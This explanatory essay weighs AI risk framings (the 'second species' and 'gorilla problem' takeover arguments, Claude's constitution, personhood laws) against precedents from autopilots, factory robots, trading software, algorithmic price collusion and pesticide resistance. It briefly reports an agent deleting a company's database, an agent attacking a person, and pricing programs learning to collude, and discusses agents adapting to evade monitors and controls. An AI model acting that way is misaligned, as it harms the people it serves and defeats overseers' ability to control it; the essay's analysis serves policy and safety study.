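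Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document describing the character it hopes Claude will have. The document calls Claude "a genuinely novel kind of entity", different from a science-fiction robot, a digital human or a simple chat assistant. For instance, Claude can lack lasting memory and run as many copies at once. Askell and colleagues consider its moral status "deeply uncertain", so Anthropic has committed to keeping the files of retired models and interviewing each model about its preferences when it retires. It also lets some models end conversations with abusive users. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down, but admit to some discomfort about asking this of something that might have interests.

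### Gorillas and the second species

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes a passage on evolution from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future except what humans allow them. He calls the prospect of AI putting humans in the same position the "gorilla problem".

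In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) explains how it could happen without any machine becoming conscious or inventing its own goals. The danger, as Wiener described it, is that a capable machine pursues a goal that isn't quite what people want, as Clark's boat did on a small scale.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to make the argument more exact. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. He defends four premises:

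1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo supports the second premise by pointing out that many kinds of training reward pursuing goals. He supports the third by arguing that human desires are complicated and that developers lack adequate tools for shaping an AI's goals. He claims only that there is a significant chance all four premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which is still far too high to ignore.

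### Three separate claims

The word "species" can imply that AI has a mind, that it will compete with humans for control, or that people owe it moral consideration. "Mind" can mean the ability to reason and plan or the capacity to have experiences. The table uses the second meaning.

| | Does AI have a mind? | Could it rival humans for control? | Do people owe it moral consideration? |
|---|---|---|---|
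| Suleyman | No evidence of it | Mainly if people design or allow it | No |
| Clark | Irrelevant to his argument | Yes | Not part of his argument |
| Russell and Ngo | Not needed for their argument | Yes | Not part of their argument |
| Askell and colleagues | Uncertain | Its abilities may come to rival or exceed ours | Uncertain, so take care |

A chess program can beat its owner without feeling anything, and a more general program might outmanoeuvre a government in the same way. A mouse almost certainly has experiences but poses no such threat. It can also make sense to treat a system with consideration before settling whether it has a mind, just as a demolition crew checks a building because somebody might be inside.

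The last two claims can conflict. If an AI system might seize control, its developer should confine it, deceive it in tests and delete it when necessary. But any of these actions could wrong the system if it has interests. Askell and colleagues try to respect both possibilities by prioritizing human oversight for now and promising more autonomy as trust grows.

### What the precedents recommend

Human relations with animals offer two precedents for AI. The history of gorillas, whose more capable rival was humans, suggests not creating such a rival, or at least making sure beforehand that it can be controlled. Animal welfare law suggests protecting creatures that probably suffer, without making them legal persons. In 2022, for example, Britain extended its law on animal sentience to crabs and octopuses after a review of the scientific evidence.

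Inferring pain from behavior is much harder with AI than with animals. In one experiment, hermit crabs that received electric shocks were less likely to abandon a good shell than a poor one, which suggests that they weighed the shock against the shell instead of merely reacting. The crabs couldn't have been imitating someone else's account of pain, whereas a language model is trained on millions of such accounts and could describe suffering convincingly whether or not it suffers.

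Contact between unequal societies is a grimmer precedent. Suleyman mentions colonisation as a harm that came with past growth, and hopes AI will be different because this time people are building a new continent instead of plundering one. Others compare AI to the colonists rather than the land, and Harari makes a milder version of this comparison when he calls AIs "immigrants". Hernán Cortés had only about 500 soldiers when he landed in Mexico in 1519, but tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule helped him take the capital two years later, and smallpox killed many of its defenders. For AI, this precedent would suggest worrying about anyone who might side with a powerful system for their own advantage, such as a company or government that expects to profit from it.

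The gentlest of these comparisons is to raising a child, which Rozenshtein (2026) adopts in his title, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*. If the comparison holds, developers should explain rules as well as impose them, correct faults early and grant freedom gradually, all of which Anthropic says it is trying to do. Askell and colleagues point out that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive. An AI company can also release a million copies of a badly trained model, which has no equivalent in parenting. The comparison conflicts with Russell's because parents normally expect to give up control, while Russell wants to prevent humans from losing it.

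### Whether intelligence brings control

Much of the species framing depends on the idea that a more intelligent species controls a less intelligent one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on AI regulation, assumes that intelligence gave humans dominion over the planet. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and a lead author of Claude's constitution, likes the second species argument as a short explanation of the danger but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

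Greater intelligence does not always give one species control over another. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits, as Australia's failure to get rid of the cane toad shows.

Carlsmith also questions whether intelligence best explains the control that humans do have. People with brains much like ours have existed for at least 100,000 years, and for most of that time they lived in small bands with little power over most other species. The main later changes were farming, writing, machines and larger societies. Cortés's victory over the Aztecs likewise did not depend on a difference in intelligence between the two sides.

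If accumulated knowledge and cooperation in large numbers gave humans control, AI systems could have both. Humans needed thousands of generations to build their culture, but a language model absorbs a large share of it in training. Developers can also copy a trained model or pass on what it has learned far more easily than a teacher can train a successor.

Russell's definitions make the step from intelligence to control look shorter than it is. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. The definitions are very similar, but a brilliant strategist locked in a cell has little power. An AI system could likewise make excellent choices among the few actions open to it. Whether it then gains power depends on what people connect it to and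 whether it can get more access for itself.

Humans also have a chance to choose what AI systems want, test them and switch them off, which the gorillas' ancestors could not do with early humans. Carlsmith notes that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. But they may voluntarily give up some of this control, as Samuel Butler expected, because the machines are useful.

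Russell rejects the idea of ranking AI on a single scale of intelligence. A search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. It makes more sense to ask, as Ngo does, whether AI will surpass people at the specific tasks they rely on to keep control. These probably include persuasion, long-term planning, hacking and acquiring money, and researchers can test AI on each. The human takeover of the planet shows that such a change can happen, but it is a single case with several possible causes, so it is very weak evidence of how likely another is.

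### The cultural-technology account

The most developed alternative comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. The paper argues that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents. It compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know.

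A market price condenses what thousands of producers and buyers know about a product into one number, so nobody has to understand the whole supply chain. A language model does something similar with text, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Both kinds of summary leave things out, which can be dangerous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

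Farrell and colleagues draw on different precedents and have different worries. They ask whether models will make culture more uniform, and how the companies that own the models will share the gains with the people whose writing they use. The past remedies they cite include editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. None of these arose automatically, and all needed repeated revision.

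The account fits a chatbot that summarises and rewrites text much better than it fits an agent. The agent at PocketOS deleted a company's database, and a library catalogue can't do anything comparable. Farrell and colleagues distinguish large models from "more agentive systems", which they thought had made much less progress, but scaffolding can turn a large model into an agent. They could reply that this doesn't give the model the human ability to revise its picture of the world and invent new goals. That may be right, but the agent didn't need to do either to delete the database.

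Their comparison with bureaucracies is more useful here than the one with print, because bureaucracies do act. A tax office can seize the wrong person's savings although no official intended it, and people have created appeals, auditors and ombudsmen to deal with such errors. Companies that deploy agents could offer appeals too. But a bureaucracy acts through officials, who can refuse an absurd order or explain themselves afterwards. An agent's refusals depend on its training, and its explanations may be invented.

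### Personhood and the categories in between

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were probably thinking about rivers and lakes at least as much as about software. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, specifically addressed AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and make their owners and users responsible for any harm the systems cause.

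Legislators cannot settle whether an AI system is sentient by declaring that it isn't. They don't need to settle this to decide on legal personhood, which is a practical arrangement that lets an entity own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons even though they have no feelings, and the law protects dogs from cruelty without making them persons.

The best reason to deny AI personhood is that an AI agent has no assets to pay for harm it causes. Making it alone answerable would therefore have the same drawback as treating it as an independent contractor. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) cites a warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that personhood could allow "responsibility laundering", in which people use a machine to avoid responsibility. A law could require AI persons to hold insurance, but it could just as easily require that of their owners.

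Other proposals treat AI as something between a thing and a person. Ning and Ding describe one that would make AI systems "legal actors", with duties but not a person's full rights, and another that would subject capable agents to legal duties without making them persons. In practice, developers would have to train their agents to refuse illegal instructions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy toward goals that people set. The term fits most current agents well, but it doesn't settle who should pay when one does harm.

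Ning and Ding propose a three-tier scheme based on how deeply a system is involved in computing, the physical world, social life and reasoning. Industrial robots and recommendation algorithms would stay under stricter product law. Makers and deployers of companion robots and AI tutors would owe duties of care, and the systems themselves would gain limited protections, including one against arbitrary deactivation. Future systems with long-term goals and deep involvement in all four areas could receive qualified personhood, similar to a company's. Regulators would reassess a system after major updates, which suits agents better than a single test before sale.

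But the scheme gives most weight to social ties, which are a poor guide to danger. A coding agent that can wipe out a company's records could fall into the lowest tier because it forms no relationships, and Ning and Ding expect failures in that tier to be traceable to specific technical malfunctions. A companion robot could gain some protection from being switched off. Lonely people may well deserve protection from losing a companion without warning, but requiring the company to give notice would provide that without giving the robot any rights.

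Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, without granting them personhood. The gorilla of the title is AI, which policymakers overlook while they discuss rules for tools. They say their claim is about what the systems do and implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. They criticise fitting AI into inherited categories such as product or platform, but their own remedy also borrows from the past, drawing on the separation of powers and federalism. Those arrangements work partly because officials in different branches have different interests and resist one another. Several copies of one AI model, placed in different institutions to check each other, might all make the same mistake.

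## Do autopilots, industrial robots and trading algorithms already supply the precedent?

For decades, people have given machines authority without settling whether they were tools, employees or minds. Autopilots fly most of an airline journey, factory robots swing heavy arms near people, and trading programs can commit their owners' money a thousand times a second. After each of these technologies caused a disaster, people wrote rules for it. If those rules worked and AI agents are the same kind of machine, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society already knows most of what to do.

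### Aviation and the ironies of automation

An autopilot holds the course, height and speed that the pilots select, which changes the pilots' main job from flying to watching. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating an industrial process in this way may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when something unusual happens. But people are bad at watching a system that hardly ever fails, and their skill at running it by hand fades without practice. A more reliable system gives them less practice, and they still have to take over in the conditions it can't handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

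Air France flight 447 is the best-known example. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The airspeed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and one of the two copilots pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

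The fault was small. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigator, the left-hand display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. The engines worked throughout. But neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. The warning also had a design flaw. Below 60 knots, the computers discarded the readings that triggered it, so it could stop while the aircraft was still stalled.

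The BEA found that safety planning had wrongly assumed a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The crew of flight 447 lost control of the flight path, which also kept them from understanding what was wrong. The investigators made 41 recommendations, on subjects from pilot training to cockpit displays, and American and European regulators later required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls.

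The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses this crash to illustrate what she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. The BEA largely avoided assigning blame this way because its task is to prevent accidents, and the law separates its work from judgments of liability. It listed the copilots' errors, but also explained how their training and instruments led to them.

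In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a system that Boeing had added, called MCAS, used authority that the pilots didn't know they had given up. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it acted on data from a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). A similar failure killed 157 people in Ethiopia five months later.

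Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that a US House of Representatives committee accused Boeing of concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, and before the aircraft could carry passengers again, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. Every aircraft received this simple correction. But the FAA, which had the strictest approval process in transport, had certified the original design without catching that MCAS could crash an aircraft after one part failed.

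Aviation shows that an industry can delegate a great deal to machines while becoming much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died worldwide for every 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts account for some of the improvement, so these figures can't isolate the effect of rules about automation.

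### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to act. Drivers get far less training than pilots and aren't required to practise taking over.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and struck a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that count against both driver and manufacturer. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. Pressing the accelerator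 had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and a message had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. But the car had detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian without sounding an alarm or braking.

Tesla stated in the owner's manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Tesla also had a system that locked inattentive drivers out of Autopilot. McGee had triggered it 23 times in three months, and he often got around it by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. Tesla recorded this and did nothing that changed his behaviour.

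In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla was ordered to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). It had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial (Electrek, 2026). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensation. If the cap is based on the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes, its total bill would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million.

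In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car which brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it. The second point is a fair objection to one of the three features the claimants said were missing, but a weaker one to geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on roads where Tesla's manual said not to use it. Geofencing would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and the claimants' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The claim therefore depends on whether he took the risk because he trusted Autopilot.

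If the verdict stands, it will be good evidence that courts can divide responsibility between a person and a machine's maker without putting it all on the person. The law's treatment of other crashes is less clear because Tesla tends to settle. It settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*) and a case about a parked fire truck in September, before a jury could hear it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

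Elish's worry fits an earlier case better. In 2018 a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, but not Uber. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

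Regulators have had mixed results. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to give drivers more warnings. It was able to use a software update, which is much faster than replacing a part. Four months later the federal road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

### From fences to force limits

In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts because the robotic system that normally fetched them was not working properly. One of the robots hit him from behind and killed him. He is usually considered the first person killed by a robot. His family argued that the system should have had an alarm to warn people when a robot was approaching, and a jury ordered the system's manufacturer to pay them $10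 million.

The robot could not detect a person, so the obvious remedy was to keep people away from it. An American standard for industrial robots appeared in 1986, and factories put the machines behind fences with gates that cut the power when opened. A fence works whatever the robot's program does, so nobody has to predict the program's mistakes. Its weakness is that somebody must eventually go inside to clear a jam or make a repair. Larry Layne, a government researcher, found 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year, although the number of robots grew a great deal.

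Manufacturers later wanted robots to hand parts to people, which a fence prevents. The newer standards allow this if the robot stays within measured limits. One method is to slow or stop the robot when a person comes too close. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to detect someone and another 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the arm covers about 0.25 metres if it slows steadily. The robot must therefore begin to react when the person is at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error.

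Another method lets the robot touch people but limits the force. A 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization gives limits for 29 points on the body, based on tests of when 100 volunteers began to feel pain. The limit for a steady squeeze is 140 newtons on the chest, about the weight of a 14-kilogram bag, and 65 newtons on the face.

These limits apply to the whole job. A robot arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can be lethal with a knife, so whoever installs it has to assess the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings as well as the arm. The 2025 revision of the main standard dropped the term "collaborative robot" and refers only to collaborative applications. The same reasoning applies to language models.

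### Trading at machine speed

Financial firms delegate decisions about when and how to trade to software. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. American market regulators later reported that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% before recovering most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000.

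The program followed its instructions, but they left out something its owner cared about, a problem Norbert Wiener would have recognised. Investigators still disagree about how much of the crash the program caused. The futures exchange disputed the regulators' account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake sell orders had added to the selling pressure that day.

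Futures prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. The stock market's general halt wasn't triggered because it required a 10% fall. Regulators lowered that threshold to 7% and added limits for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

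The market-wide halts worked as intended in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days during the pandemic panic and the market reopened each time. The limits on single shares did less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, which made it harder to value funds that held the affected shares.

Trading halts protect the market from the combined effect of everyone's orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in November 2010 to stop faulty programs at individual firms. Brokers must have controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if the orders would put the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

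Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its trading system failed. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one, which still held a disused program. On 1 August 2012 a setting meant for the new software activated the old program, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order and so kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

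Averaged over the time the program was trading, the loss was

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute.

Nobody could have read this figure off a screen at the time, because Knight realised the loss later, when it got rid of the shares. But it gives a fair idea of how much a limit would have saved. If the software had stopped itself once its losses reached $20 million, it would have run for about two minutes, and Knight would have lost about $440 million less.

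A limit on the size of its holdings would have worked even faster. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Together these grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that held them already had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in the first second at that rate, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. If it had been, and the loss had stayed in proportion to the holdings, the mistake would have cost about $140,000. Knight knew how to do this, since one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

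It relied instead on people watching. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. Then the engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those as well. People who rarely intervened had to diagnose a strange fault at once, on a system too fast for them, a predicament Bainbridge had described 29 years earlier.

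Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* describes the case as the SEC's first enforcement of its market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The rule required the right safeguards, but for a year nobody outside the firm noticed that Knight lacked them.

Even a firm that has limits can make them too easy to ignore. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. But the trader could dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings and send the rest to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

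### Prices that nobody agreed on

In all these cases somebody could see that something had gone wrong, but programs that set prices may do harm without malfunctioning. Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by letting two simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market.

Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous round. It kept a table with a score, Q, for every price p in every situation s. After each round it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

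Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, and max Q(s′, p′) is the best score available in the new situation, s′. δ sets how much later profit counts, and α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs first tried prices largely at random, then gradually settled on those with the highest scores. They could not communicate, and the formula has no term for the competitor's interests.

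Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the possible gain from not competing:

Δ = (π̄ − π_c) ÷ (π_m − π_c),

where π̄ is the average profit at the end, π_c is the profit under normal competition and π_m is the profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly. If competition would earn each seller 100 and a monopoly 150, a profit of 142.5 gives Δ = 85%. The programs reached about that level in the main experiment. With four sellers the figure was still above 50%.

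To test whether the high prices reflected collusion or just a failure to learn to compete, the economists forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their old level. Undercutting was unprofitable because the programs had learned to punish it, and economists regard such punishment as the mark of collusion.

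The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market far simpler than a real one, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Later work makes the problem harder to dismiss. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose where competing stations had apparently all adopted pricing software. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found that agents built on language models also reached high prices, and did so quickly.

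Competition law has trouble with collusion between pricing algorithms because it targets agreements. The main American statute prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and European law requires an agreement or a concerted practice. A company that watches its rival's prices and independently decides to match them breaks neither law. This rule was sensible for human managers, since no court could order them to ignore a rival's prices, and collusion between people usually leaves emails or witnesses. But two programs can arrive at collusive prices without either owner knowing. American prosecutors had stronger grounds when they sued the rent-setting company RealPage in 2024, because competing landlords had given it their data.

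The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing programs that punish rivals for cutting prices. Investigators could identify these programs using Calvano and colleagues' method of feeding a program a rival's price cut and recording its response. No one can run that test on a manager, so the law may be easier to apply to a program than to a manager once legislators stop requiring an agreement between firms.

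### What a general-purpose agent lacks

The rules that worked best governed machines that could do only a limited number of things. Engineers could measure when these machines were close to doing harm, and somebody had the duty and the power to investigate accidents.

| Machine | What it can do | What people can measure | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilot | Move control surfaces and change thrust | Speed, height, angle to the air | A national body such as the BEA |
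| Factory robot | Move an arm within its reach | Force, speed, distance from people | Workplace safety inspectors |
| Trading program | Send and cancel orders | Money at risk, price changes | Market regulators |
| Pricing program | Set a price | Prices and margins | Competition authorities, if they suspect an agreement |
| General-purpose AI agent | Whatever its connected programs allow | Spending, messages, deletions | Often only its deployer or its victim |

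An AI agent's range of actions is the easiest of these to fix. An agent given only the permissions its task requires can do as few things as a trading program. But much of a general-purpose agent's value to buyers comes from its ability to use a browser, a command line and somebody's email. Tesla's experience suggests that companies won't always enforce even their own written limits if customers like to exceed them.

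A short list of actions also doesn't guarantee safety. The pricing programs had 15 possible moves, all legal, but the pattern of moves they made caused harm.

Harm is harder to measure with AI agents. Financial losses can be measured as well for agents as they could for Knight, and a deployer can also cap how many files an agent deletes in an hour. But no instrument measures defamation, bad advice or a broken confidence. A second AI model can judge each action, but its judgement is a fallible opinion, whereas a force sensor measures whether a force exceeds 140 newtons. The old rules are therefore most useful for actions that software can count, such as payments and deletions, and least useful where the harm depends on meaning.

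AI agents most clearly lack a system for investigating incidents, and nothing about the technology prevents one. After flight 447 crashed, an international convention obliged France to investigate, and search teams spent 23 months finding the flight recorders on the ocean floor. After an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he investigated it himself with a reader's help. The public account of the deletion at PocketOS came mainly from the company's founder and its cloud provider, who both had reputations to protect. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, but these mostly involve deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so neither case would clearly qualify.

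Investigators of an AI agent would have an advantage over the BEA. Nobody could fly the same crew into the same storm again, but a laboratory could rerun an agent as often as it liked if it had the exact model, instructions and saved files. Those records might not be available, because airliners have to carry recorders but someone running OpenClaw at home can delete everything afterwards.

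## Do controls last against something that adapts to them?

A fence that kept people away from a factory robot in 1986 would still work today, because the robot doesn't adapt to it. Bacteria and insects can't plan, yet a drug or pesticide that kills nearly all of them may be useless a decade later. People who trust ordinary precedents expect sandboxes, audits and monitors to keep working on AI agents, while their critics expect agents to adapt to these controls. Medicine and farming have the longest record of controls that stop working and of attempts to make them last.

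### How resistance evolves

Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and a hundred of them have a mutation that lets them survive an antibiotic. The drug kills the rest. The survivors pass the mutation to their descendants, and if they double every hour, there will be a billion resistant bacteria within a day. This takes only variation, selection and inheritance. The mutation existed before the patient took the drug, and the drug only changed which bacteria left descendants. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to their neighbours, sometimes across species.

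*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. Another 3.57 million people died of resistant infections that might have killed them anyway. The paper forecasts that resistance will cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050.

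The death toll from resistant infections also depends on how many people get infected. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from these infections fell by more than half among children under five but rose by over 80% among people aged 70 and older. Naghavi and colleagues credit the fall among children to preventing infections, which reduces the need for drugs that still work.

### The refuge calculation

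Since 1996 farmers have planted cotton, maize and other crops with a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes them produce a protein poisonous to certain insects. The protein is in every Bt plant and doesn't wash off as a sprayed pesticide can, so selection for resistance is strong. Biologists expected resistance from the beginning. *Towards evolutionary predictions* describes how they used population genetics to plan a strategy against it, which regulators then made compulsory.

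The strategy relies on the fact that insects carry two copies of each gene. If a resistance gene has a frequency q of 1 in 1,000 and insects mate at random, the share with two copies is

q² = 0.001² = 0.000001,

and the share with one copy is

2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.001998.

If a resistance allele has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, then among a million insects, one has two copies and about 2,000 have one. That frequency is at the top of the range that researchers found in two moth species before Bt crops, according to *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance*.

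Insects with a single copy therefore carry nearly all the resistance genes. If the plants produce enough toxin to kill those insects too, only insects with two copies survive. Farmers also plant a refuge, a nearby plot without the toxin, where ordinary insects thrive. An insect with two copies almost certainly mates with one of these, and their offspring each inherit only one copy, so they die if they feed on the Bt crop.

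Suppose a million insects feed on the crop and 100,000 on the refuge. The refuge insects have 200,000 copies of the gene between them, 200 of which are resistant. The double carrier adds two more, so the resistance gene's frequency among the survivors is 202 ÷ 200,002, or 0.101%. The same arithmetic shows what happens when either half of the strategy is missing:

| Strategy | Survivors on the crop | Frequency of the resistance gene afterwards |
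|---|---|---|
| High dose with a refuge | 1 | 0.101% |
| Dose too low to kill single carriers, with a refuge | 1,999 | 1.08% |
| High dose without a refuge | 1 | 100% |

With the low dose, the frequency grows about tenfold in one generation and reaches almost 10% in the next. Without a refuge, a single survivor can't breed, but a region with a billion insects would have a thousand survivors, and they could mate only with one another.

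### Where the strategy held and where it failed

*Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) reviewed 25 years of monitoring, divided into 73 cases that each cover one pest species in one country and one toxin. The insects remained as susceptible as ever in 30 cases, showed early warnings of resistance in 17, and had practical resistance in 26, up from three in 2005. *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability* (Tabashnik and Carrière) defines resistance as practical when more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop protects itself less well in the field. In the 16 such cases known by 2016, practical resistance took just over five years on average to develop (Genetic Literacy Project, 2017).

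*Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019) compares how well Bt cotton controlled the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton, in three countries. American growers planted refuges of cotton without the Bt toxin, later added mass releases of sterile moths, and eradicated the insect from their cotton. India also required refuges, but few farmers planted them, and the bollworm became resistant first to cotton with one toxin and then to cotton with two. In China's Yangtze valley, many farmers bought cheaper second-generation hybrid seed, about a quarter of which grew into plants without the toxin. These plants served as an accidental refuge, and early signs of resistance there reversed.

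The American success doesn't show how much refuges achieve on their own, because the sterile moths helped too. India's failure is easier to explain. A farmer who plants a refuge loses part of a crop, while everyone in the district benefits.

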